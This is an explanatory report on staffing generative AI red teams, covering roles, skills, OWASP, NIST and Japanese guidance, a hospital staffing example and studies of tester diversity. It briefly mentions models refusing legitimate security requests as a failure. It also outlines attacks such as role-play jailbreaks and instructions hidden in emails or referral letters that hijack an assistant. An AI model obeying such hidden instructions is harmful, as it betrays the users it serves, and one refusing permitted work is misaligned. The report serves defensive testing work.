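# Building and staffing a generative AI red team: skills, training and the sharing of findings

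## What is a generative AI red team, and why is it staffed differently from a security red team?

A generative AI red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack or misuse its AI systems, so that it can find and fix failures before they do harm. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video, and the products built on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and tools that read and answer email. The practice and many of its first practitioners came from computer security. Microsoft's team, one of the oldest, began with security experts. It now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons, as its leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, said in an interview for CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). A conventional security team would have had little use for these specialists, but an AI red team has a use for them because of the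 way AI systems fail.

### Basic terms

The US government's definition of a red team comes from network security. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group authorised to imitate a likely adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. With an AI system, the attack may be just a conversation. For example, a bank's red team might spend two weeks trying to talk the bank's chatbot into revealing other people's balances.

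The blue team defends the system and fixes what the red team finds. At the same bank, these are the engineers who watch the chatbot's logs and rewrite its filters after the red team gets past them. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds a neutral white team, which helps set the rules of the exercise and referees it. Practitioners call it purple teaming when attackers and defenders work side by side through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

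A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a user tells the model to play a character who has no rules, and the model answers, in character, a request it would have refused if asked directly.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The Microsoft team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an attacker who sends a user an email containing hidden commands, which the user's email assistant carries out when it reads the message. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel. NIST calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for text that a user types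 in directly to override the developer's instructions.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, databases or a browser. One might read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. NIST describes an agent as running in a loop, where the model's output triggers an action and the result goes back to the model as input. Hostile text that enters the loop, such as text from a web page, can redirect the agent's later steps.

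A security failure lets someone take data, gain access or control a system. A safety failure is harmful output or behaviour by the AI system, whether or not anyone attacked it. The same technique can cause either. Early jailbreaks were best known for extracting drug recipes, but Siva Kumar reports in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that attackers also use jailbreaks for conventional exploits such as deleting database tables.

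### From military exercises to Microsoft's AI red team

The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 Microsoft feature, describes US Defense Department exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies. Computer security borrowed the terms a few decades ago.

Red teams were late to test machine learning. By Siva Kumar's account, academic researchers had been warning since 2002 that nobody was building AI systems with security in mind. Later researchers fooled an image classifier into labelling a panda as a gibbon, but industry paid little attention. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, though CSO Online gives the year as 2019. The team looked for ordinary security holes and for ways to fool classical machine-learning models,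 which sort or score things but don't generate text. It also expected the usual opponents. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating nation-states and other persistent, well-equipped attackers.

Then the team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, and the team's tools, catalogue of failures and procedures stopped working. "We had to retool completely," Siva Kumar told CSO Online. The attacks that the team had built for older models did not carry over to a system that converses. The team also had to reconsider who the attacker was, and it added a persona to the nation-states. It calls this persona "a teenager with a potty mouth", meaning someone with no technical training, a lot of spare time and a talent for provocation.

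Some evidence supports taking the teenager seriously. The team searched the forums where people trade jailbreaks. According to Siva Kumar's account in SC Media, simple scripts such as "Do Anything Now" were everywhere, but the team found none of the algorithmically generated strings of characters that researchers had used to get past filters. Public forums are a skewed sample, since a well-funded attacker has no reason to post there. Even so, the result suggests that a red team needs inventive writers as well as people who can do the mathematics.

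Meanwhile another group at Microsoft, led by the researcher Forough Poursabzi, was studying whether generative models could hurt people through bias or error, with or without ill intent. According to Ray, the two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. The scope has kept widening, and Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) lists multilingual harms, alignment failures (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) and forms of abuse specific to one professional field. The company concedes that no single internal team can supply all the expertise this requires.

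The volume of work also grew. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. According to SC Media, apps and features made up 45% of the products and models 24%, with plugins and copilots accounting for the rest. DIGIT, a technology news site, put the operations for 2024 alone at 67, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives more than 100 for 2025. None of these figures measures how many serious failures the team caught or missed.

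### Why these failures call for different people

Ordinary software usually does the same thing when it gets the same input, so a tester who finds a hole can usually reproduce it for an engineer. A language model typically picks each word partly by chance. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outsiders, told CSO Online that the same attack might work one, ten or ninety times in a hundred. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If each try is independent, a tester who repeats a one-in-a-hundred attack a hundred times has more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it work. The team needs people who can script long runs of attempts under varying conditions, and who will report an attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) where a security tester might report only that the hole exists.

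Harm can also occur without an attacker. Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible in the legal case that followed. A team that only imitates intruders would have had no reason to ask about funeral travel, whereas somebody from the refunds desk might have tried it early on. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore do not assume hostile intent, and a tester may imitate either a criminal or an ordinary user.

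Some ordinary users are already distressed when they start using an AI system. Siva Kumar gives the example of people who turn to an AI assistant after the death of a pet, and warns that a system may deepen their distress or give them bad medical advice. Testing for this takes someone who can convincingly play a distressed person and recognise a damaging reply, and security training teaches neither skill. Siva Kumar admits in the same SC Media column that the industry handles security failures better than psychological ones because it has been dealing with them for longer.

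Failures can also be harder to recognise in generative AI red teaming. In a security test the evidence is often plain, since the tester either has the password file or does not. But when a model produces a fluent page about a toxin, most security engineers could not tell whether the method it describes would work. A red team that cannot tell will either raise false alarms or miss real failures. Using a second AI model as the judge only partly helps. Bullwinkel and colleagues found such judges serviceable for hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in specialised areas such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

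Cybersecurity also has this difficulty when the system under test can write programs. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the same tool can protect a network or break into one. They write for Scale, which has a commercial interest in such testing, and they want security experts to examine what a coding agent has built and decide whether it is dangerous. They also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, so the reviewer has to know what legitimate security work looks like.

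Other judgements depend on culture. A reviewer who learned the language at school may miss a coded reference to self-harm or an insult with a local history. Siva Kumar reports that his team's members are fluent in 17 languages between them, and that 95% speak more than one. He explains why the team hires multilingual people but doesn't compare it with a team that lacks them, so we can't tell from his account how many more failures they find.

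### Benchmarks and penetration tests

Organisations often buy or build something else and call it red teaming, and these substitutes need different staff. One substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that testers put to every model in the same form, usually with automatic scoring. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes an early example with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A fixed set lets testers compare models. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues report a violation rate of 44% for the leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download) and below 16% for every closed frontier model.

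Red teamers give up that comparability. They change their prompts as they go, press harder where the system looks weak, and tailor the exercise to the product, which is why Ofcom warns that results are hard to compare between exercises. In return, they can find problems that nobody had thought to list. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this their main argument for keeping red teaming and benchmarking separate. A benchmark measures harms that its designers already understood, and a model with new abilities may cause harms that no existing benchmark covers.

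Red teaming and measurement inform each other, but Microsoft gives them to different people. Its red team looks for problems and, Ray explains, passes those it finds to a measurement team, which works out how much of a threat each one poses. The latest Microsoft report still lists adversarial testing and systematic measurement as separate activities. A company that hires only people who can run benchmarks will measure known problems well but may not find new ones.

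The line between red teaming and penetration testing is harder to draw. In security usage, a penetration test is an authorised search for as many exploitable weaknesses as the testers can find in the time available. A red team picks a goal, such as stealing a particular set of records, and pursues it as a real adversary would, typically over weeks or months and with little warning to the defenders, so that the exercise also tests whether anyone notices. This description comes from *What is Red Team?* by Penetrify, a vendor, but it fits the older government wording in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, where a red team exercise is a simulated attack under real-world conditions.

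By that standard, much AI red teaming is closer to penetration testing. The testers often work openly on a product that has not yet launched, and they look for many kinds of failure at once. Few of them measure whether the blue team notices an attack. But AI red teaming also covers harmful output, which would have been outside a penetration tester's scope. A manager who commissions "AI red teaming" should therefore ask which kind of testing is on offer and whether it covers the whole product. Sherrets compares the model to an engine and tells clients to "red team the entire car", meaning the databases, payment systems and customer records the model connects to.

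Security people remain on the team because of those connections. Siva Kumar sums up the experience by saying that traditional exploits "still rule". *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, goes further and argues that AI red teaming is best understood as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. It recommends that security teams learn how AI systems fail and that AI teams adopt the security profession's habits, including formal rules of engagement. This is a position paper that does not test the merger it proposes, and its argument fits the case of the hijacked email assistant much better than that of the grieving user. Agents strengthen the argument. Microsoft's AI and conventional red teams are still separate organisations, but Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that they work together more and more closely because an agent has all the ordinary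 flaws of software as well as the failures particular to AI.

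## Which roles and skills does the team need?

A team that has to test both a hijacked email assistant and a conversation with a grieving user needs more skills than any one profession teaches. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, lists seven in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025):

- generative AI architecture and deployment
- adversarial machine learning
- prompt engineering and the analysis of model behaviour
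- security and penetration testing
- social science and ethics
- risk assessment and threat modelling
- technical writing and communication

One person may have several of these skills. OWASP does not give a headcount, rank the skills or measure what a team misses when it lacks one, so the list is best read as the judgement of experienced practitioners. The technique chapters in OWASP's guide show what each skill is for, as does the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), a government guide for companies that develop or supply AI systems.

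### The seven competencies in an exercise

In the example of the bank whose red team tries to get other people's balances out of its chatbot, the person who knows AI architecture starts by drawing the system, which consists of a model, the bank's standing instructions to the model, a searchable store of documents, some filters, and a connection to the account database. This person finds out which parts the bank built and which it rents, and traces where the model's output goes. If the model writes database queries, a customer who can steer the model may be able to change what the database does. A team without this skill tends to test only the chat window because it can't see the other parts.

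Adversarial machine learning deals with attacks on what a model has learned and on how it learns. In membership inference, for example, a tester works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models often give more confident answers about records from their training data than about new ones, and a tester can detect the difference by comparing many answers. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a model trained on a financial institution's transactions, where this attack could reveal who has taken out loans. A tester would not notice the problem in ordinary conversations with the chatbot. A bank that rents a finished model and never trains it on customer data faces much less risk from this attack, and can probably borrow a specialist for a few days. It still needs someone to check whether an outsider could plant false documents in the store that the chatbot searches.

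Writing prompts is closer to interviewing than to programming. The tester might ask for another customer's balance, get a refusal, and try again in other words or over a longer conversation. In *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Daniel Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, compares attacks on AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people. The tester then analyses the system's behaviour, repeating each attempt with small changes to see whether a failure was a fluke. OWASP suggests flagging a prompt as a possible weakness even if it takes 15 attempts to work. A team without this analytical skill may record a single refusal as a pass.

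The penetration tester examines everything around the model, such as logins, access rights and the interfaces between programs. If the prompt tester gets the chatbot to request somebody else's balance, the penetration tester checks whether the database returns it. It won't if every request carries only the customer's own access rights, and the failure is then embarrassing but not a breach. A team that can't trace the request to the database won't know whether it has found a breach.

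Agents make this skill more important. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" when an AI system has more powers or permissions than its job requires. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems …*. If the bank lets its chatbot move money, the team needs someone who understands payment permissions as well as prompts.

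A social scientist can help find failures that show up only when replies are compared. OWASP cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models made markedly different recommendations about employment depending on whether the input was in Standard American English or African American English. At the bank, a social scientist would write pairs of loan enquiries that differ only in dialect, send each one many times and compare the advice. Each reply might look polite and sensible by itself, so a tester who reads transcripts one at a time would pass them all. The social scientist also watches the bank's own staff, who may come to trust the system so much that they stop checking it. Training in ethics helps with questions that the facts alone don't settle, such as whether the chatbot should bring up debt counselling with a customer who has only asked for a bigger overdraft.

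No team has time to attack everything, so somebody has to choose the targets before testing starts. The risk assessor works out who might attack the system, what they would want and how much damage they could do. OWASP advises beginners to start with systems that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data, and says internal tools may carry less risk than public ones. After the tests, the risk assessor estimates how each failure would affect real customers. A team without this skill may follow its own interests. It could spend two weeks getting the chatbot to swear and never test the tool that changes a customer's postal address, which a fraudster would probably try first.

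The technical writer records what the testers typed, how many times they tried and how the model responded, and explains the result to both the engineer who must reproduce it and the manager who must fund the repair. This work can determine whether a failure gets fixed. If an attack works once in thirty attempts and the report leaves that out, an engineer may try it twice, see two refusals and reasonably close the ticket.

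OWASP introduces the list with a passage from NIST, which wants red teams to have expertise in the field where the system will be used, but none of the seven entries covers that expertise. OWASP separately advises working closely with regional experts and domain specialists, who can supply context and validate findings. This may be enough for a bank, where the fraud department is nearby. In medicine or biology, it could bring the specialists in too late. A doctor who sees only the finished findings can throw out false alarms, but has no chance to suggest a failure that the testers never thought of.

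### What OWASP's 2026 manual adds

OWASP published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on 20 October. It divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the first phase in the draft released for public comment in July included choosing the right mix of skills, along with setting objectives and rules of engagement.

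The later phases require skills that are not on the 2025 list. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack can last beyond a single chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. This work requires someone who knows how agents store and reuse information.

The team needs statistical skills for the reporting phase. The draft includes false-positive rates and a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 3% of the time has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, so a manager who sees only the 3% may badly underestimate the risk from a patient attacker.

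Fixing the problems the team finds requires defensive engineering. Under the draft, the team pairs every confirmed attack with something that helps the blue team detect it, and adds the attack to the automated tests that engineers run when the software changes. Someone on the red team, or working closely with it, must be able to write those tests.

OWASP has not withdrawn the earlier guide, and its project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists both documents. A manager can still use the seven competencies as a hiring checklist but should add agents, statistics and defensive engineering.

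### Who does what in the Japanese guide

Besides the right skills, a red-team exercise needs people to approve it, supply a system to attack and repair that system afterwards. The Japan AI Safety Institute assigns these duties in the March 2025 version (1.10) of its guide.

The central role is the attack planner/conductor, who designs the attacks, carries them out and reports the results. The Institute expects this person to know attack methods, past cases and defensive measures, to have the technical skill to attack a system, and to be ethical and able to talk to everyone involved. The planner must also be independent of the manager responsible for the system. If an organisation cannot find enough people like this, the Institute suggests that its own security experts work with a third party.

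The planner works with "AI system experts", by which the Institute mostly means people who know the field where the system operates, along with data scientists. For health care it names doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. These experts contribute especially when the team writes its risk scenarios and when it prepares the final report. A risk scenario describes what could go wrong, such as a customer seeing a stranger's balance, and an attack scenario describes how somebody could make that happen. Domain experts are often better at writing risk scenarios, while the planner is often better at writing attack scenarios.

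The development and provision manager runs the product and is not part of the red team. The manager explains how the system works, provides a test environment and helps judge what a failure would mean for the business, then draws up the improvement plan and carries it out. The Institute also makes the manager responsible for finding the budget and staff for the exercise. This is awkward because a serious finding may delay the manager's own launch, and the manager has some control over how much time the testers get. The Institute asks that the manager's involvement not compromise the planner's independence, but leaves companies to work out how to ensure this.

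Senior management approves the exercise and takes responsibility for it. Enterprise risk staff look beyond information security at risks to the whole organisation, and help with the risk scenarios, the final report and the improvement plan. The Institute adds that if the AI system connects to other systems, someone who understands those connections should take part. At the bank, this might be the engineer who looks after the payments system.

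In a small company, one person will fill several of these roles. The planner should not also be the development manager, because that person would be testing their own product.

### Policy and legal staff

Lawyers are most useful before and after the attacks, and neither guide makes them permanent members of the attacking team. OWASP lists legal and compliance staff among the groups that a mature red team works with, and advises a first team to include ethics or compliance specialists "if possible".

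Policy staff write down what the system must not do, so that testers know which outputs count as failures. OWASP describes an exercise on a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about the legal blood alcohol limit, the chatbot answered based on the laws of English-speaking countries. A tester who knew only how to attack models might have accepted the answer because it was fluent and correct for those countries.

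Lawyers help set the rules of engagement, which define what the testers may do. Google's rules, as Fabian and Rosenblatt describe them, limit its red team to systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they may not access real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They also keep a detailed log, which protects them if somebody later asks who did what. When outsiders take part, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information, security measures, subcontracting and audits.

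A detailed record of failures can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Burt's *Harvard Business Review* article *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (2024) covers documentation and legal privilege as part of coordinating an exercise. Privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. It depends on how and why people create a document, so a lawyer who joins after the report has circulated within the company may be too late to claim it. Privilege usually means that fewer people see the report, but they must still include the engineers who need to fix the problem.

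### Microsoft's and Google's teams

Microsoft's red team includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, as well as military veterans, people who have been in prison and people who never finished college, according to Siva Kumar's column in SC Media. Siva Kumar writes that they share integrity and a willingness to learn.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, from the same team, argue that red teaming needs people for their subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence. For example, before a new model goes to customers, the team checks that the model cannot provide such things as a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol, and this check needs someone with the relevant scientific expertise.

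Cultural competence requires knowing a region's culture as well as its language. Siva Kumar describes team members as "cultural natives" of their regions, with native proficiency in languages other than English, because a harm that is obvious in Telugu or Mongolian may not appear in the English test set. Emotional intelligence is the ability to tell how a reply would feel to the person receiving it, such as a grieving user.

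As with the team's languages, Microsoft does not compare its team with a narrower one. The case for subject expertise is the strongest of the three because model judges do worst in specialised fields. Emotional intelligence plausibly matters too, but it is hard to hire for because no degree certifies it. To test for it, a manager could show candidates a few transcripts and ask how different users would react to each reply.

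Google appears to disagree. It pairs its AI specialists with its traditional red team, and Fabian calls a strong attacker mindset "the most critical asset" and says most red teams already have one. Many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics. In a joint exercise, the traditional team may break into an internal system and move through the network to the systems that feed an AI model, where the AI team takes over.

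The two companies mostly describe different work. Google's AI Red Team imitates hostile governments, criminals, activists and malicious insiders. It draws on a separate Trust and Safety team's red teaming for content abuse and on Google DeepMind's research for new attacks. An attacker's mindset helps a tester get into a system or persuade a model to comply, but not judge whether the model's description of a toxin is accurate. An organisation that worries mainly about security failures can follow Google and build on its existing red team. To test for safety failures, it will also need some specialists like Microsoft's.

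### What an employer asks for

In August 2026 Microsoft advertised a more technical post, *Principal AI Security Researcher* (2026), on its Security Research purple team, which is separate from the AI Red Team. The base salary in most of the United States was $142,800 to $274,800. Applicants needed a doctorate and at least three years' experience, a master's degree and four years, a bachelor's degree and six, or "equivalent experience". Self-taught attackers could therefore qualify, although they would need substantial experience for such a senior post.

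Microsoft preferred candidates who had found and exploited real vulnerabilities, had attacked AI systems and could write attack tools in Python. It also wanted them to have a practical understanding of agents and to be able to turn an attack into a defence and explain it to both engineers and executives. The duties range from prompt injection to training-data poisoning, so one person in this post would cover nearly all of OWASP's list.

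The exception is social science and ethics. The advertisement mentions only familiarity with responsible AI principles, and the new hire would work with a separate Responsible AI team. One advertisement for one senior post can't show what employers in general want, but it suggests that a company can find most of the technical skills in one expensive person and will have to look elsewhere for somebody who can judge harm to a distressed user.

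### What the EU code asks of evaluation teams

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". A bank or hospital that only uses such a model is not one of these providers, though other laws may apply to it.

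*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) holds companies that sign it to a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour" in model evaluations. Results must be accurate and reproducible, and must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Examples of good practice include using large enough samples, testing for statistical significance, repeating runs under varied conditions and inspecting outputs closely. When people label the outputs, the team can withhold details that might bias them, or report how often the labellers agree. A team would struggle to do this without someone trained in statistics and experimental design.

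The code also requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Few people could judge all four. Penetration testers could competently assess the risk of cyberattacks, but would know little about how a long conversation changes someone's political beliefs.

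Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are exempt if their model is similarly safe to one that has already met the code, or if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A shortage of qualified people can therefore excuse a company from outside evaluation, so regulators have a reason to care how many there are.

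### Staffing a test of a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's notes, letters, test results and medication list, and writes a one-page summary for the doctor before an appointment. The supplier has trained the model further on the hospital's old records. The hospital wants a red team to test the assistant before doctors use it.

OWASP suggests that a first team include an AI engineer, a security expert and, if possible, an ethics or compliance specialist. On the hospital's team, the third place should go to a doctor, because neither the engineer nor the security expert can tell whether a summary is safe to act on. The security expert, a penetration tester, leads the exercise and assesses the risks. The engineer maps the system, writes the test prompts and keeps the records. The hospital's lawyer approves the rules of engagement but does not join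 the team.

A team of eight would add a pharmacist, a ward nurse, a data scientist who knows adversarial machine learning, a social scientist, and a lawyer who specialises in medical and privacy law. Most of them would work part-time. The pharmacist and the lawyer, for instance, might join only to write the risk scenarios, check the relevant results and review the report.

The exercise would run much the same way with either team. Management approves it, and the manager responsible for the assistant provides a test copy and a diagram of the system. The doctor then proposes a risk scenario, such as a summary that leaves out a serious diagnosis. The penetration tester turns it into an attack scenario, in which somebody hides instructions in a referral letter. The engineer runs the attack many times, the doctor reads the results, and the manager has to fix whatever they find.

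The testers should use invented records, following Google's rule on customer data. Invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, so the doctor, and in the larger team the nurse, should write some with the abbreviations, contradictions and missing pages that hospital staff see every day.

| Possible failure | Team of three | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a referral letter makes the assistant leave out a diagnosis | Finds and judges it | Finds and judges it, with a better estimate of how often the attack works |
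| The summary contains details from another patient's record | Finds it, but needs outside advice on the hospital's legal duties | Finds it and judges the legal consequences |
| The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy | Judges it easily, but may not read enough summaries to find it | Judges it easily and is more likely to find it |
| The summary lists a blood thinner that the patient no longer takes | May find it; the doctor can judge clear cases | The pharmacist finds it and judges the effect on new prescriptions |
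| The summary omits a swallowing problem recorded only in the nursing notes | Probably misses it | The nurse looks for it and judges it |
| Summaries are less complete for patients who spoke through an interpreter | Probably misses it | Finds it by comparing matched records, and judges the harm |
| An outsider can work out whether a named person's record was in the training data | Probably misses it | The data scientist finds it and the lawyer judges it |
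| Doctors come to trust the summaries and stop opening the full record | May suspect it, but cannot measure it | The social scientist can look for it in a supervised trial |
| The summary gives the wrong dose for a premature baby | Cannot judge it reliably | Still needs a specialist in newborn care |

The table is inferred from what each profession knows, and no hospital has tested these two teams against each other. Part of the larger team's advantage is that it has more time to read. Suppose the assistant leaves something important out of one summary in a hundred, at random, and any clinician who compares the summary with the full record will notice. At ten minutes each, a doctor can check 60 summaries in ten hours. The chance that none of them contains the error is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If the pharmacist and the nurse each check another 60, the chance of missing it falls to about 16%.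 The doctor's and nurse's reading doesn't help to find an error that only a pharmacist would recognise.

Three people are probably enough for a small pilot in which doctors still read every full record, because a failure the team misses is then less likely to reach a patient. The hospital needs the larger team, or at least the pharmacist and the nurse, before it lets doctors rely on the summaries. If the children's ward will also use the assistant, the hospital should add the specialist in newborn care next, before a second penetration tester.

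## Does the mix of testers change what is found?

In its generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (July 2024), NIST says the quality of red-teaming results is "related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself". It cites no experiment for this claim and doesn't say how strong the relation is. NIST recommends teams that are diverse in demographics and discipline, know the field where people will use the system, and understand the local culture. It also suggests a role for members of the public, who may lack expertise but bring their own experience and work best in large groups. Where specialists are scarce, NIST suggests having experts correct or check the prompts these testers write.

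A nurse on the hospital's team could change the result in three ways. The nurse might make the AI assistant fail more often than an engineer does. The nurse might cause different failures, such as a summary that omits a swallowing problem, which the engineer would never have thought to test for. Or the nurse might judge a summary dangerous after the engineer has approved it. The hospital should spend its money differently in each case. If nurses are mainly better judges, engineers can run the tests and a nurse can read the results. If nurses mainly think of different failures, the hospital needs a nurse before testing starts.

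### Finding more failures

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one of the largest early exercises. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay. Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. The worker picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. The assistant ran on one of 12 models, which the researchers assigned at random without telling the worker.

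This design works well for comparing models. With the same pool of testers, models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The design is much less useful for comparing testers. Ganguli and colleagues did not know the workers' professional expertise. They collected the attacks anonymously, so they could not check whether age, gender or ethnicity made a difference.

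About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The dataset therefore mostly reflects the habits of those 50 people. They may have been unusually good at the task or just had more time for it. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded quantity.

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), directly tested how testers' race and gender affect what they find. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States attacked a company's language model in 8,360 conversations, which averaged about 16 turns. Some testers had to draw out hateful or stereotyped remarks about a particular group, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest.

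Members got the model to break at least one rule in 41% of their attacks, against 35% for outsiders. Outsiders were slightly more likely to get it to break the rule named in the instructions (29% against 26%). Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.30), so Weidinger and colleagues found no good evidence that members are better attackers.

They could still have missed a modest advantage. A study needs about 1,000 attacks from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 41% and 35%. It needs more if each person makes many attacks, because attacks by the same person tend to be similar.

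Weidinger and colleagues had expected members of a group to know the tropes that real abusers use against it. But many stereotypes may be so familiar that outsiders can use them just as well. Drug interactions are less widely known, so a hospital can infer little from the result about whether a pharmacist would attack its AI assistant better than an engineer would.

### Finding different kinds of failure

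Two testers can each make a model fail in 30 of 100 attempts and find entirely different problems. A team has to sort the failures by type as well as count them to see the difference.

Ganguli and colleagues offer an early hint that experts find different problems from crowdworkers, though the difference may have little to do with expertise. They compared their crowdworkers' attacks on text models with the findings of domain experts who had red-teamed the image generator DALL·E 2. Both groups found bias, harassment and misinformation, but only the experts reported copyright and trademark problems. This may be because an image generator, unlike a text model, can reproduce a logo.

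Weidinger and colleagues compared what testers talked about in three exercises: their own, Anthropic's, and a public contest at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2023. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a company's model had flagged because the model behaved badly. Software grouped up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 topics, which reviewers then named. The table gives six of these topics, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

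| Topic | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

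Testers focused on different topics in each exercise, but in all three they largely ignored advice and recommendations, the topic real users flagged most. Users may flag an answer for being useless as well as harmful, so the last column isn't a list of safety failures. But a red team at a bank or hospital would still want to know about bad advice.

The last column might support bringing in the public, but people may find everyday failures only if they are asked to use the system as they normally would. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that experts are best at simulating sophisticated attacks, while members of the public can reveal failures in everyday or unplanned uses that experts don't anticipate. Anthropic's crowdworkers were also members of the public, yet they hardly tested advice. Anthropic had asked them to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", rather than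 to seek ordinary help, such as with choosing a mortgage.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) presents another public exercise as a response to criticism that in-house teams are not diverse enough and favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name. To show that the public does better, organisers would have to give an in-house team the same system and compare what the two groups find.

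### Experts and non-experts in recent exercises

Many exercises since 2025 have used experts, but they are hard to compare with exercises that used lay people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises in which people did the attacking, and an appendix sorts some of them by who took part. It lists nine with domain experts, four with expert red-teamers, two with crowdworkers and one with the general public. One exercise appears in both expert groups, but none appears under both an expert heading and a lay heading.

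The expert and lay exercises differ in too many ways besides their testers to be compared easily. All 12 expert exercises date from 2025 or 2026, and the three lay ones from 2022 to 2024, so the experts attacked newer models. The experts often had longer as well. Feffer and colleagues put the crowdworkers' task in Anthropic's exercise at under an hour, while the domain-expert exercises whose length they record lasted from hours to weeks. The expert exercises also tend to be small, with fewer than 100 testers in at least nine of the 12. The results of one, a copyright exercise at an academic medical centre, would be difficult to compare with those of a crowd trying to make a chatbot swear.

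The gap may exist partly because technical researchers seldom work with other specialists. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people about their red-teaming work. Several thought that harm depends on law, language and culture, and one thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would notice things that computer scientists miss. None of the 22 had red teamed language models with experts from outside computer science.

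It hardly takes an experiment to show that a tester's languages matter, since someone who can't read Yoruba can't hold a conversation in it or judge the reply. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that qualified testers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and that researchers built the standard test sets in English. An organisation with Nigerian customers will therefore probably need longer to find these testers, and may have to train some itself.

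### Judging the same output differently

In the STAR study, testers' backgrounds made the clearest difference when people rated the conversations. Raters used a four-point scale to judge whether the model had broken the rule. When an attack concerned a particular group, the researchers normally had members of that group rate the transcript, but they also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

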